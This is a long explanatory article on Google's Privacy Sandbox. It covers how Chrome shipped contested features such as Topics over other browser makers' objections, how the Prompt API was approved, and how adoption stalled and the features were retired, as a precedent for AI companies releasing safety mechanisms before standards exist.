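# Releasing AI safety mechanisms before standards exist: what the Privacy Sandbox precedent shows

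## What was the Privacy Sandbox, and who decides what a browser does?

The Privacy Sandbox was a Google programme, begun in August 2019, to replace third-party cookies in its Chrome browser. These cookies are small files that let an advertising company recognise the same browser on different websites. Google planned new browser features that would serve many of the same purposes while revealing less about the user. It released most of them in 2022 and 2023, often without the agreement of other browser makers. In October 2025 it confirmed that the cookies would stay and announced that it would retire most of the replacements.

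AI companies are now in a position similar to Google's in 2019. They design their own safety mechanisms and release them before any standards body has settled what such mechanisms should look like. Google, a dominant developer, shipped contested protective features and then removed them. Any lesson that AI companies and the governments watching them draw from this is an argument by analogy, and it depends on some facts about browsers that most users have no reason to know.

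### Browsers, engines and cookies

A browser fetches files from a website's server, and its engine turns them into the page on the screen. Three engines account for nearly all use of the web: Google's Blink, used in Chrome; Apple's WebKit, used in Safari; and Mozilla's Gecko, used in Firefox. Google develops Blink in the open as part of the Chromium project, so other companies can build browsers from the same code, as Microsoft does with Edge. On iPhones, even Chrome runs on WebKit.

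Chrome is the most widely used browser by a wide margin, though estimates of its share vary. StatCounter, a web analytics company, put Chrome at 65.6% of worldwide use in September 2026, compared with 18.7% for Safari, 6.3% for Edge and 2.9% for Firefox. Cloudflare, a network company, put Chrome at 68% in July, while its share on Wikipedia and its sister sites was 53.9%. By any of these counts, a feature found only in Chrome can reach more than half of web visitors, but a website that depends on it needs an alternative for the other 32% to 46%.

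Websites make requests of a browser through an API (application programming interface), a defined set of commands that one program can send to another. A page with a map, for example, can use an API to request the user's location, and the browser gets the user's permission before sharing it. A page can use only the commands that the engine's developers have built. Most of the Privacy Sandbox consisted of new APIs.

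A cookie is a short string of letters and numbers that a website gives a visitor's browser, which stores it and sends it back on the next visit. A shop can use one to remember what is in a customer's basket. A cookie from the site the person chose to visit is called a first-party cookie. Most pages also contain images, social media buttons or advertisements supplied by other companies. Those companies can set cookies too, which are called third-party cookies.

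Suppose a woman looks at a pair of walking boots in an online shop. The shop's page includes an invisible image from an advertising company, AdCo. When her browser fetches the image, AdCo's server also sends a cookie containing an identifier, K7F42, which the browser stores. The next morning she opens the sports page of a newspaper's website, which sells its advertising space through AdCo. Her browser contacts AdCo to fill the space and sends K7F42 with the request. Without needing her name, AdCo can recognize the browser that was looking at boots yesterday and show her the boots again, which advertisers call retargeting. If she buys them, the shop's confirmation page also contacts AdCo, which can then tell the shop that the advertisement led to a sale. The shop and the newspaper exchange nothing with each other. AdCo uses K7F42 to link her activity across thousands of sites into a long record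 of what she reads and buys.

Safari, Firefox and Brave, a smaller browser that competes on privacy, limit tracking and third-party cookies by default (Beugin, Barford and McDaniel, *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs*, 2026). In Chrome, users mostly have to opt in to such limits. Google held that a browser should not cut off third-party cookies until advertisers had a replacement. In Google's open letter *Working Together to Build a More Private Internet* (2023), the programme's head of product management gave two reasons. The first was that without effective advertising, websites would move their content behind paywalls or close. The second was that blunt restrictions drive trackers to more covert methods such as fingerprinting. Fingerprinting recognises a browser from its particular combination of settings and hardware, and users have no easy way to delete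 a fingerprint as they can a cookie.

### What Google built

Beugin and colleagues, who measured the use of Privacy Sandbox features over their whole life, count 18 that Chrome turned on by default at some point and seven more that Google proposed but never built. Five of the 18 changed the browser's own behaviour. The other 13 were APIs, which did nothing until a website or an advertising company chose to call them. The table describes five of these APIs, using the past tense for those that Google has since retired.

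| Feature | Purpose | What the browser did or does | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Advertising by interest | Sorted the sites a user visited into categories and gave advertisers some of the user's recent top categories | 2023 |
| Protected Audience | Retargeting | Stored the "interest groups" to which advertisers had assigned the user, and ran the auction for advertising space on the user's own device | 2023 |
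| Attribution Reporting | Measuring whether advertisements lead to sales | Matched advertisements with later purchases and sent delayed, deliberately imprecise reports | 2023 |
| CHIPS (Cookies Having Independent Partitioned State) | Partitioned cookies | Keeps a third party's cookies in a separate store for each site the user visits | 2023 |
| FedCM (Federated Credential Management) | Sign-in with an account held elsewhere | Passes the sign-in between the site and the account provider without third-party cookies | 2022 |

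In the walking boots example, AdCo would have used Protected Audience to have the browser store the shopper's interest in boots. When she visited the newspaper's site, the browser would have run the ad auction locally and displayed the winning advertisement. The design aimed to keep AdCo from learning that the person reading the sports page was the same person who wanted boots. Attribution Reporting would have linked the advertisement to her purchase inside the browser, then sent AdCo a delayed report with random noise added so that nobody could tie it to her. CHIPS gives AdCo one cookie identifier at the shop and an unrelated one at the newspaper, so the cookies alone no longer connect the two visits.

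The advertising features' benefit to privacy depended on removing third-party cookies, a step Google postponed several times and then abandoned. As long as those cookies still worked, AdCo could ignore Protected Audience and go on using K7F42, leaving the woman with the boots no better off. In October 2025, Chavez (2025), the Google vice-president in charge, announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would keep CHIPS and FedCM but retire Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting, citing their low adoption.

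### Why rivals distrusted the plan

Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, and it also makes the browser in which its competitors' advertisements appear. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, reported revenue of $109.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026, including $77.3 billion, or 70%, from advertising. Only $7.0 billion of that came from Google's network of other companies' sites and apps, and the other nine-tenths or so came from search, YouTube and other Google properties. The dependence on advertising has lessened somewhat as Alphabet's cloud business has grown. Search and related revenue made up about half of Alphabet's total in the third quarter, down from roughly 55% a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

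That split explains most of the suspicion. When someone searches for "walking boots" on Google, she is on Google's own site, so Google can see what she wants without a third-party cookie. AdCo has no website that people visit, so if third-party cookies disappear, it can no longer see what she does online. Google loses some of the information it collects on other companies' sites but keeps what it learns on its own.

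The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, received complaints like these in autumn 2020 and opened an investigation in January 2021. One complainant was the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group that accused Google of abusing a dominant position. The CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) lists three concerns: that rivals would lose the ability to track users while Google kept it, that Google would use Chrome to favour its own advertising services, and that Chrome's users would face unfair terms. The CMA made no finding that Google had broken the law. It stopped the investigation in return for binding promises, including one not to design the features in Google's own favour.

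The CMA (2025) later attributed part of the industry's concern to a lack of information. Outsiders did not know what criteria Google would use to choose between designs, or how well each design met them. They also had little trust in Google's stated intentions, given its commercial incentives and the absence of independent scrutiny. A developer's conflict of interest gives rivals good reason to want evidence from someone else, even though it does not show that a feature fails to protect privacy. Little such evidence was available in the programme's early years.

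### Drafts, shipped features and standards

Each browser maker decides what its own browser does, within the law. No outside body has to approve a new feature, and the institutions around browser makers rely on persuasion.

The main one is the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation that includes browser makers and many other companies and institutions. It publishes technical standards for the web by consensus but cannot compel anyone to implement them. The W3C charges its small Technical Architecture Group (TAG) with "stewardship of the Web architecture". Designers of new features can ask the TAG for a review, which the W3C handles in a public repository, but they do not have to follow its advice.

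Individual browser makers also publish opinions of proposed features, called standards positions, which can be, for example, positive, neutral or negative. Mozilla publishes them for Firefox, and Apple's WebKit team does so for Safari. Website developers can take a negative position as a sign that the feature will probably not work in that browser, but Google can still add the feature to Chrome.

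Arguments about the Privacy Sandbox often depend on the status of a document or a piece of code. A draft, for example, is a document that describes how a feature would work. Any company can publish one, so its existence does not mean that anyone else has agreed to it.

A shipped feature is working code that is on by default for a browser's ordinary users. Google's *Proposal lifecycle in the Privacy Sandbox* describes how a feature reaches that point in Chrome. Engineers first announce an intent to prototype, and discussion begins. They then build the feature behind a flag, a setting that developers must switch on for themselves. They may next run an origin trial, in which registered websites try the unfinished feature on a limited share of real visitors. Finally, they announce an intent to ship. Some of these steps need approval from the Chromium project, but the W3C has no vote.

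A standard, which the W3C calls a Recommendation, requires much more. Under its 2015 process, the W3C asked for significant review by members and the public. The group behind a specification also had to show evidence that people had built the feature and that separate versions of it worked together. The member organisations then carried out a final review.

If a standard needs evidence from working code, somebody has to build the feature before the standard exists, and Google broke no rule by writing code first. In its own guide, Google said only that Privacy Sandbox features "may become" standards. The quarrel was over whether a company should turn a feature on for most of the web's users while the makers of the other engines still object to it. Beugin and colleagues record that Google often shipped without consensus from Brave, Mozilla and Apple, and that other browser makers published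 rebuttals of several proposals, including Topics. Google acknowledged the disagreement in its 2023 letter and said it would carry on, since "progress can't always wait on consensus".

Google could therefore add nearly any feature it liked to Chrome, although from 2022 its promises to the British regulator limited this. It could not make Apple or Mozilla copy a feature, or make a newspaper or an advertising company call the API.

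### What counts as an AI safety mechanism

The closest AI counterpart to a feature like Protected Audience is a safety mechanism, meaning a technical feature or published rule that a developer adopts to make harm from its AI models less likely. One example is a filter that blocks requests for help in making a biological weapon. Another is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the images a model generates that lets other software recognise them as machine-made. A company can run the filter by itself, but the watermark does little good unless the sites where people see the images check for it.

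This definition is based on a mechanism's purpose and leaves open whether it works, because people may disagree about that for years. As Google conceded in its letter, some critics found the Privacy Sandbox APIs insufficiently private, while others complained that the APIs did not reproduce the tracking that cookies allowed. Google rejected both views. Measurement did not settle the question quickly either. Beugin and colleagues report that Google often tested its proposals on non-public browsing data, which made its results hard for outsiders to reproduce, and that external evaluations found limits to the privacy it claimed. They recommend that developers evaluate such guarantees precisely and reproducibly before releasing their proposals to real users.

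Even perfect data would not have settled the whole disagreement, because part of it was about which baseline to use. A short list of interests reveals little compared with a third-party cookie that follows a person across the web, but it is a new disclosure in a browser that already blocks those cookies. The same argument can arise over AI safety mechanisms. A model with a filter against dangerous requests is presumably safer than the same model without one, but a critic can reply that the proper comparison is with not releasing the model at all.

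## How did Chrome ship a feature that other browser makers opposed?

In 2023, Chrome shipped Topics, the Privacy Sandbox feature that gave advertisers information about a user's interests. By then Apple and Mozilla had opposed it, and the TAG, the W3C's architecture group, had said it did not want the proposal to go any further. Google could ship it anyway because Chromium's rules leave the decision to a small group within the Chromium project, and three members of that group approved the release.

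### FLoC, the first attempt

Topics was Google's second design for advertising by interest, after Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC). FLoC used an algorithm to sort people with similar browsing histories into groups of a few thousand, called cohorts. Websites could request the label of a visitor's cohort from the browser, such as "43A7", but advertisers had to work out for themselves what the members of that cohort tended to buy.

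The TAG objected that a site could record the cohort of a visitor whose name it already knew, and so learn something she had never told it. If the site kept recording her cohort, the changes might identify her or reveal more. The TAG also objected that it was hard to predict which cohorts would indicate something sensitive, because no person had chosen what they meant. Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC* called the underlying idea compelling but found that the design could create significant risks if Google deployed it widely.

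Google ran an origin trial of FLoC in a limited number of countries and ended it in July 2021. The feedback was overwhelmingly negative, according to WP Tavern's *Google Abandons FLoC in Favor of New Topics API*, and some WordPress contributors proposed blocking FLoC on WordPress sites. Google explained little at the time. IAPP's *Google changes plans to replace third-party cookies* (2022), citing a Financial Times report, attributed the decision to feedback from the advertising industry and noted that Google itself cited privacy concerns. Vinay Goel, the programme's product director, announced FLoC's replacement in January 2022 in *Get to know the new Topics API for Privacy Sandbox*. FLoC never became a default feature of Chrome, so in this case the trial stopped a flawed design.

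### How Topics worked

Google proposed replacing the machine-made cohorts with a list of 349 topics with readable names, such as "Fitness". To exclude sensitive subjects, it used only topics that appeared in both its own advertising categories and those of the IAB, an advertising trade body. In March 2022, Josh Karlin, a Google engineer, asked the TAG to review the design. His request and the two years of argument that followed are in the W3C's *Early design review for the Topics API* (2022).

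The woman who looked at walking boots can serve as the example again. As first proposed, Topics would have handled her visits like this:

1. She opens the boot shop's site, where code from AdCo, the advertising company, calls the Topics API. Chrome looks only at the site's domain name and files the visit under a topic, say Fitness. It leaves out sites where nobody calls the API.
2. At the end of the week, Chrome works out her five most frequent topics.
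3. She opens the newspaper's site and AdCo calls the API there. Chrome picks one of the five at random and keeps to that choice on the newspaper's site for the week. On another site it may pick a different one, which makes it harder for two sites to work out that they have the same visitor.
4. In 5% of cases, Chrome gives a topic drawn at random from all 349.
5. Chrome releases one of her real topics to AdCo only if AdCo has called the API for her on a page about that topic in the past three weeks. Otherwise AdCo receives an empty list.

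A site could receive up to three topics, one for each of the previous three weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Kills Off FLoC, Replaces it With Topics*. Chrome did the sorting on the user's device. It returned an empty list in incognito mode, for new users, and for anyone who had switched Topics off.

The check in step 5 addressed one of the main complaints about FLoC, because a site could no longer get from the browser any interests it couldn't have observed itself. The check also favoured big companies. AdCo could receive more topics as more sites carried its code, while a small competitor with code on a few dozen sites would mostly get empty lists.

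### How much could a user deny?

The random answers ensured that every topic had at least some users. They were also supposed to give people plausible deniability, because anyone could say that a topic reported about them was random. The numbers in the proposal are enough to check how plausible that claim would be.

Suppose Fitness really is among the woman's top five. Chrome gives a real answer 95% of the time and chooses each of the five equally often, and there is a tiny extra chance that the random draw also lands on Fitness:

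P(Fitness reported, if it is in her top five) = 0.95 × 1/5 + 0.05 × 1/349 ≈ 0.19

If Fitness is not among her top five, only the random draw can produce it:

P(Fitness reported, if it is not) = 0.05 × 1/349 ≈ 0.00014

If 100 out of 10,000 users have Fitness in their top five, Chrome will report Fitness for about 19 of them. It will also report Fitness for an average of 1.4 of the 9,900 users who don't. About 93% of the Fitness reports are therefore true, and a user who said "that was just the random one" would be right about one time in 14.

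The figure of 1 in 100 is close to typical, because each user's list holds five of the 349 topics, which means the average topic is on 1.4% of lists. Users can more plausibly deny having a rare topic. If only 1 user in 1,000 has the topic, a report of it is true 57% of the time, but a second report from a different week raises that above 99.9% if the user's top five haven't changed.

This simplified calculation covers one answer from one week. It assumes that every user has a full list of five topics and that AdCo knows nothing else about her. It also ignores the check in step 5, which would hold back many of the true answers and change the proportions. "True" means only that the topic was on Chrome's list, and Chrome could easily assign a site the wrong topic because it used only the domain name.

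The TAG's more practical objection was that someone trying to explain away an embarrassing ad on a shared computer could hardly be expected to know how a particular browser API worked. Karlin replied that he did not expect users to understand the mathematics, and that sharing a computer carried a far greater risk of embarrassment than Topics did.

Google put more weight on how long it would take to recognise the same person on two sites. Karlin cited a Google study, which found that for the vast majority of users this would take tens of weeks of visits to the same two pages, whereas a third-party cookie needs one visit. TAG members appreciated the study but noted that everyone who wrote it worked for Google, and asked for an analysis by somebody with no browser or advertising business.

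### The objections

Apple responded first. In *Request for position*, published in April, its engineer John Wilander (2022) gave ten reasons why Topics was not a good addition to the web. His main reason was that Apple had spent ten years keeping what one site learns about a person away from other sites, and Topics would share such information by default. He also argued that sites that already knew a lot about someone could use Topics to learn more over time, such as when a user's interests went from honeymoons to baby clothing to lawyers. Wilander doubted that a browser maker could draw up a safe list of topics, because what counts as sensitive differs between cultures and individuals. He found the sample list biased towards affluent Western lives, for example because it grouped all non-Western music under "World Music".

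Mozilla's response was negative too. Peter Snyder, Brave's head of privacy, called Topics "at root the same idea as FLoC" in *Google’s Topics API*. By February 2024, Safari, Firefox and Brave had all declined to implement Topics, citing privacy (*A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data*, 2024).

The TAG took longer, and its members disagreed. One said in April 2022 that Topics was definitely better than FLoC. Another argued the following January that third-party cookies were worse than Topics, and that delaying such efforts would prolong the current state. Nevertheless, the group's initial view, which Amy Guy posted on 12 January 2023, was that Topics did not achieve its own privacy goals and "appears to maintain the status quo", and the group did not want the proposal to proceed.

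Part of the TAG's reasoning was that users could not decide which companies learned which topics. Settings would not fully solve this, because people's circumstances change without warning. In a meeting, members discussed someone who has a miscarriage. She is not going to edit her advertising preferences, and in some places an interest in baby products that stops overnight could put her in danger. The group also worried that if only some browsers had Topics, sites that relied on it might turn away people who used other browsers.

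Michael Kleber (2023) replied for Google on 9 February. He accepted that without changes or new information Topics was "not likely to gain multi-browser support" or to advance towards a W3C standard. But he said Chrome could not remove third-party cookies, which it then expected to do in 2024, until some replacement was available, so advertising companies would continue testing Topics during 2023. He offered to resume the discussion after the cookies were removed if the TAG preferred, but the TAG chose to continue it.

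More than four months before asking for permission to ship the feature, Google conceded that other browser makers would probably not adopt it. Chromium's procedure treated this as a risk to weigh, so it did not by itself block the launch.

### What Chromium asks for before a launch

The Chromium project trusts a group called the Blink API owners to decide which features reach users. A team needs one approval from them to start an origin trial and three to turn a feature on by default. The owners approve a request by writing "LGTM", for "looks good to me", on a public mailing list.

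Chromium's *Launching Features* sets conditions for the steps between prototype and launch. A first origin trial can last for six Chrome versions. Each extension adds at most three more and requires the team to show substantial progress on things like the specification, the TAG review and the tests. Before the final request to launch, the team needs a complete specification that the TAG and the other browser makers have had at least a month to comment on.

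According to the guide, Chromium prefers consensus but does "sometimes ship features over the objections of other browsers or the TAG". If the TAG has commented and is not satisfied, the API owners should see evidence that the team took the comments seriously and tried to resolve the concerns, though the team does not have to succeed.

Chromium's *Blink Values in Practice* defines two kinds of risk that enter the decision. Interoperability risk is the chance that other browsers will never adopt a matching version, so the feature works in only one family of browsers. Compatibility risk is the chance that a change will break existing websites, either now or when the feature has to change later. A high-risk feature can still go ahead if the API owners expect it to move the web forward significantly. The project's example is WebUSB, which lets web pages communicate with USB devices. When browser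 makers disagree about values, the team has to look for a compromise, but if it finds none, the API owners "will often approve" an important feature anyway.

The project defends this by saying that every engine ships some features before the others do. It expects teams that ship first to write specifications and tests good enough for a second engine to work from. These help a rival that wants the feature but has not built it yet. Apple and Mozilla did not want Topics at all, and a better specification would not have changed that.

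### The June 2023 approval

Google sent its request to ship Topics to the Chromium mailing list in June 2023. The request listed Mozilla's and WebKit's positions as negative and the TAG's review as pending.

Rick Byers, one of the API owners, made the most careful argument for approving Topics. He acknowledged that the interoperability risk was high, because the makers of the other two browser engines opposed Topics on grounds that Google was unlikely ever to satisfy. He also said he could not predict what web advertising would look like in five years, including whether it would move behind paywalls or logins. So he looked for the choice that would harm the web least across the likely outcomes.

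Byers wrote that Chromium "shouldn't be too afraid of being wrong" about the value of Topics, because either outcome looked manageable. If the industry came to agree with Mozilla, he wrote, "We can probably unship this API without breaking any websites". At worst, Chrome could keep the command and have it return random topics. If Topics succeeded and other engines decided to support it, they would already have a reasonable design, a specification and tests. His one concern was the number of open questions about the specification, and he asked the team to mark any whose answer might later force a breaking change.

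This was sound engineering. Chrome returned an empty list in so many ordinary situations that any competent site using Topics already had to handle one. When Google later asked to remove the feature, about 13% of page loads were using it, but Chromium's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* rated the risk of breakage as low for much the same reason.

But Byers was considering the harm to websites and to other engines that might want Topics. Users faced a different kind of harm, because removing a feature does not undo its earlier disclosures of their interests. The argument also did little for browser makers that did not want Topics at all. A TAG member asked how anyone could stop a popular site from checking for the API and giving visitors without it a worse experience. Kleber answered that any browser could add the command and have it always return an empty list. The TAG pointed out that Apple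 and Mozilla would still have to build part of a feature they had rejected, just to protect their users from being shut out.

By 26 June the request had its three approvals. Two days later Alex Russell, who had not voted, asked why the feature had to ship if the TAG was about to comment. He also criticized the TAG, which he thought had failed to give useful technical guidance. That criticism had some basis, since Karlin had asked the group in May 2022 which part of the browser's programming interface the new command should belong to and still had no answer 13 months later.

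Peter Linss posted the TAG's comments on 29 June. The TAG repeated its concerns about consent and about sites that required Topics, and asked what a site could do if Chrome put it under the wrong topic. Yoav Weiss, who had approved the request, stood by his decision after reading the comments. He wrote that none of the points seemed to require changes that would break sites later, so Google could deal with them after launch. Two colleagues agreed. An inconclusive answer to Karlin's earlier question came the next day.

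### Two baselines

The review stayed open for another eight months. Karlin answered the June questions in August, correcting the TAG's suspicion that Chrome was classifying sites that had never called the API. In February 2024 the TAG closed the review as "unsatisfied". In the closing comment, again posted by Linss, the TAG attributed the dispute to a disagreement about goals. Google had compared Topics with a web that had third-party cookies, while the TAG wanted a design that achieved Google's goals and was as private as a web without those cookies.

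Google had a strong case for shipping if the baseline was Chrome as it stood, with third-party cookies still working. Chromium's rules for removing a feature require weighing the harm removal would do and what developers could use instead. Kleber wrote that a change that cost most websites half their revenue, without giving them a more private alternative, would fail that test. The revenue figure was Google's estimate, but the company also had to take into account its promises to the British competition regulator.

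Google also argued that people would learn things from real use that they could not learn from debate. Karlin had admitted in his first request that nobody could know how useful Topics would be to advertisers until they tried it. Kleber hoped the experience would help shape a later standard that all browsers could accept. Karlin also argued that every design leaked a little information each time it was used, including Apple's and Mozilla's own proposals for measuring advertising. The important question, he said, was how long the leaks took to add up to an identity.

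In April 2023, Martin Thomson, who worked on Mozilla's analysis of Topics, told the TAG that Google was assuming everyone had already agreed to trade some privacy for advertising. He called that assumption "presumptuous". He put the weekly disclosure at about 10.4 on the differential privacy scale, where lower numbers mean stronger protection. But he said people could not usefully argue over the right number until they had agreed that there should be a trade at all. Kleber replied that he largely agreed, and that the W3C had reached no such agreement.

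Thomson also objected to judging the privacy risk by averages. In June he pointed the TAG to two new academic papers on recognising people by their topics, and said a reader could take them as vindicating Google or refuting it. Thomson (2023) took both as signs that the effect on privacy was far from uniform, and that it might be modest for most people but significant for some. The phrase "tens of weeks for the vast majority" doesn't cover everyone else, and people with an unusual set of interests are easy to pick out.

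Google's case also depended on Chrome removing the cookies. As long as Chrome kept them, Topics added to what they disclosed. Karlin argued that a company that could already track a person across the sites it was embedded in gained nothing, since it knew far more than it could learn from Topics. But his own request to the TAG had noted that Topics showed when a subject was among a user's top five for the week, which a single tracker might not know because it saw only part of her browsing. The extra disclosure was probably small, but there was no privacy gain to offset it.

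The argument about learning also has a weakness. Origin trials let a team learn about a feature before launching it, and by June 2023 Criteo, Google Ads and Retargetly had already published early results from testing Topics. The team would learn more from a full launch, but nobody in the approval thread said which open question required one.

### The Prompt API in 2026

Three years later, the same procedure led to a similar dispute over the Prompt API, which lets a web page send text, images or sound to a language model that the browser supplies and runs on the user's device. A site can use it to caption pictures or transcribe speech without paying for a cloud service. The API is not a safety mechanism or a privacy measure, so it is relevant to Topics only as a test of whether Chromium had changed how it handles objections.

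Google announced the prototype in April 2025 and asked the TAG for a review in May. In August the TAG published a long list of concerns, chiefly that the API did not guarantee consistent quality or behaviour across browsers. Domenic Denicola, who had requested the review, replied that several of the points were false and that some of the passages the TAG quoted from Google's document did not exist. He suspected that an AI had written them. Minutes in the W3C's *Prompt API* (2025) include a remark, made two weeks before the TAG published its concerns, that the draft looked like the work of ChatGPT. The TAG apologised, withdrew its conclusion and started again. The review's formal outcome was "lacks consensus".

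Deepti Bogadi (2026) posted the request to ship, *Intent to Ship*, on 1 April 2026. It listed Mozilla's position as negative, WebKit's as "no signal" and web developers' as "strongly positive". According to the request, Microsoft's Edge would also ship the API, with a different model. Byers asked about 14 issues from the TAG's feedback, all still open, and the team replied that it had first dealt with those it could not fix after launch. It had renamed some commands and left out some of the settings. This reply satisfied Byers, and the request had three approvals by 8 April.

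Mozilla mainly feared that developers would write their instructions to suit Google's model. A site tuned to the quirks of one model may work badly with another, so other browsers would have to imitate Google's or look broken. The W3C's *28 webmachinelearning minutes* (2026) summarise this as "calcifying around a single model" and a lack of neutrality between models. In *Lazy and Prompt* (2026), web developer Matthias Ott added that users of the API had to accept a Google policy on prohibited uses, which he considered a bad precedent for the web. He also checked the evidence for the "strongly positive" rating and found that one page Google had set up to collect developers' interest had received two replies in seven months.

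Russell, now speaking for Edge, objected on 30 April. He apologised for missing the approvals and proposed switching the API off in Chrome 148 and returning to a trial. Microsoft's experiments suggested that a different model might not handle images and sound compatibly, and he had seen little public sign of demand. Reilly Grant, of the Prompt API team, conceded that the team had "dropped the ball" on publishing developers' feedback. But he thought the trial had too few users to show what happened to websites when the model changed, and that they would learn more from a change after launch.

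Byers decided against a reversal. The new version was days from reaching all Chrome users, and Chromium normally reserved the off switch for emergencies in which users were suffering significant harm. Chrome shipped the API in early May. Edge, listed as a supporter in the request, left the API disabled. By August, MDN's *Prompt API*, a page in the standard reference for web developers, listed two browser vendors as opposed.

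The API owners did not leave it there. They met twice, and on 22 May Byers posted their conclusion that there was "significant cause for concern" about whether different browsers could ever offer compatible versions. They asked the team what it could deliver in the next three to six months on four points:

- an open set of tests, under neutral governance, for comparing how well different browsers' models perform
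- a willingness to make breaking changes to the API if that would help other browsers
- a fully open-source version that performs about as well as Chrome's
- public reports of what goes wrong on websites when Google updates its model

The owners also reused the argument that Chrome could correct a mistake later. They reasoned that sites would have to check for the API before using it, because many browsers would lack it, and that Chrome could always introduce a changed version under a new name. Russell, though, described approval to ship as "permission to pour the API concrete". The argument is less convincing here than it was for Topics, because an advertising script that gets an empty list can choose an advertisement another way, but a site that has built its main function around one model's answers may have nothing to fall back on.

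These requests came six weeks after the approvals and applied to one feature. In September 2026, Chromium's *Blink API owners* still required a team to get one approval to run an experiment and three to ship, and it did not require any other browser maker to agree.

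## What happened after the features shipped, and why did most fail?

In the summer of 2023, Google switched on Topics and the other main advertising features for ordinary Chrome users. Use grew for about a year, then levelled off around the time Google gave up on removing third-party cookies. Google shipped 13 APIs during the programme and planned by November 2026 to keep only five.

Most of the features failed mainly because Google kept third-party cookies in Chrome. Advertising companies that could still use cookies had little reason to spend money on adopting a replacement that gave them less information. But few companies had adopted the features even while Google was still promising to remove the cookies, so other causes must have contributed.

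### From release to retirement

Google announced in January 2020 that it would phase out third-party cookies within two years. By July 2022 it had moved the date to the second half of 2024. The later dates come from a timeline that Beugin and colleagues compiled and from Google's own notices.

| Date | What Google did |
|---|---|
| July to September 2023 | Turned on Topics, Protected Audience, Attribution Reporting and several other features by default |
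| January 2024 | Restricted third-party cookies for 1% of Chrome users |
| April 2024 | Announced that it would not remove the cookies by the end of the year |
| July 2024 | Abandoned the removal and proposed a prompt that would let users choose |
| April 2025 | Dropped the prompt |
| 17 October 2025 | Announced the retirement of ten technologies |
| January 2026 | Marked the retired web features as deprecated in Chrome 144 |
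| June 2026 | Proposed removing the code for Topics in Chrome 152 instead of Chrome 150 |
| August and September 2026 | Listed most of the retired web features under removals in Chrome 152 and 153 |

In January 2024, Google restricted third-party cookies for 1% of Chrome users, which let companies test the new features on real people whose third-party cookies no longer worked. Google never expanded the restriction. If Chrome accounts for about two-thirds of web use, those users make up roughly 0.7% of the visitors to a typical site.

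The ten technologies Google retired in October 2025 included several for Android phones. Chavez cited their low adoption and what the industry had told Google about their expected value. AdExchanger reported that, on the same day, the British competition regulator released Google from its promises about the programme.

### Who used the features

Two groups of researchers have measured how widely websites used the features. Beugin and colleagues covered the whole life of the programme. They used Google's published figures for the share of page loads that used each feature from January 2020 to April 2026, which come from Chrome users who have telemetry turned on. They also examined the HTTP Archive's monthly records for the 100,000 most popular sites. The HTTP Archive is a non-profit project that loads millions of websites and stores what they send.

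At its peak, Attribution Reporting was on 23.1% of page loads, Topics on 14% and Protected Audience on 5.7%. Use began to climb in mid-2023, when Google released the features and set a date for the 1% test. It had stopped growing by the third quarter of 2024.

Few companies were involved. To use Topics, Protected Audience, Attribution Reporting or two related APIs, a company had to enrol with Google and promise, in a published file, not to use them to re-identify people. Between June 2024 and July 2025, 295 companies and other organisations were enrolled at some point, with at most 266 enrolled at once. Few joined after the initial group. The top users were also largely the same companies in September 2023, 2024 and 2025.

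Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) studied the final months in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*. Every week from 23 June 2025 to 5 January 2026, they used an automated copy of Chrome on a European server to visit the 10,000 most popular websites. The crawler recorded which features ran before it touched the consent banner, then tried to click "Accept" and reload the page. On a separate visit, it tried to refuse. It succeeded in accepting on about 3,200 to 3,800 sites each week, and the main results come from those visits.

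In January 2026, CHIPS, the feature for partitioned cookies, was on about half of these sites. Attribution Reporting was on about 21% and Topics on about 17%, although the paper elsewhere gives a range of 19% to 27% for the two. FedCM, the sign-in feature, was on about 6%. Protected Audience had almost disappeared, down from about 8% in June. Shared Storage, which let companies store data across sites under restrictions, had also almost disappeared after starting at about 20%.

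Of 265 enrolled organisations, only 50 called any of the features in the first week of the crawl, and 41 in the last. These are minimum figures, because some of the others may have been active on less popular sites or outside Europe. But most enrolled companies were evidently not using the features on the sites that matter most to advertisers.

So few companies used the features that a single one could change the totals. In July 2025 the number of companies calling Shared Storage fell from 20 to three within a month. The share of sites with the feature hardly changed, because one of the three was DoubleClick, Google's own advertising business, whose code is on many sites. When DoubleClick stopped calling Shared Storage in late November, the share fell from about 19% of sites to almost none.

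The percentages in the two studies differ partly because they count different things. If a feature runs on 20% of websites but those sites receive only 5% of visits, it appears on 20% of sites but only 5% of page loads. Consent also affects the figures, because many sites hold back advertising code until the visitor accepts. Grib and colleagues accepted wherever they could, but the HTTP Archive's crawler never clicks on a banner, so its figures are a lower bound. Sites with a banner are also probably more likely than others to carry advertising.

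Grib and colleagues also used a fixed version of Chrome with every Privacy Sandbox feature switched on, whereas many real users had some of them off. So their figures are best read as the share of popular sites that were ready to use a feature. The telemetry better reflects how often the features ran in ordinary browsing.

### What it took to remove them

Google's *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome* describes removal as gradual. Engineers first turn a feature off by default but leave developers a temporary way to keep using it, then delete the code once sites no longer rely on it.

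When the Topics team asked for permission to start this process in November 2025, the feature was still used on about 13% of page loads. A small number of advertising scripts, present on many sites, accounted for most of that. Chromium's approvers agreed within five days, but Vladimir Levin, who gave the first approval, called the usage "extremely high". He wrote that the approvers would like to "reserve the right to pause the removal" if usage did not fall substantially. The team promised to accept no new enrolments and to tell every enrolled company when it would remove the feature.

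By June 2026 Topics was down to 4.9% of page loads, which is still about one page in 20. The team proposed to take it out in steps:

1. In Chrome 150, remove the advertising controls from the settings of a test group of browsers and make every call to Topics fail there.
2. In Chrome 152, delete the working code and leave a stub, a stand-in for the old command that does none of its work.
3. In test versions of Chrome 152, start removing the stub as well.
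4. If nothing broke by the time this had reached 1% of ordinary users, ask for approval to remove the stub for everyone.

Grib and colleagues extended their own crawl to 13 July 2026 and saw little change over the same months, possibly because their main crawl kept using an older version of Chrome in which all the features still worked.

Protected Audience was easier to remove because it was used on only 0.22% of page loads by November 2025. Even so, its team listed 12 commands that might need stubs, and it had to shut down the servers that companies used to run parts of the auctions.

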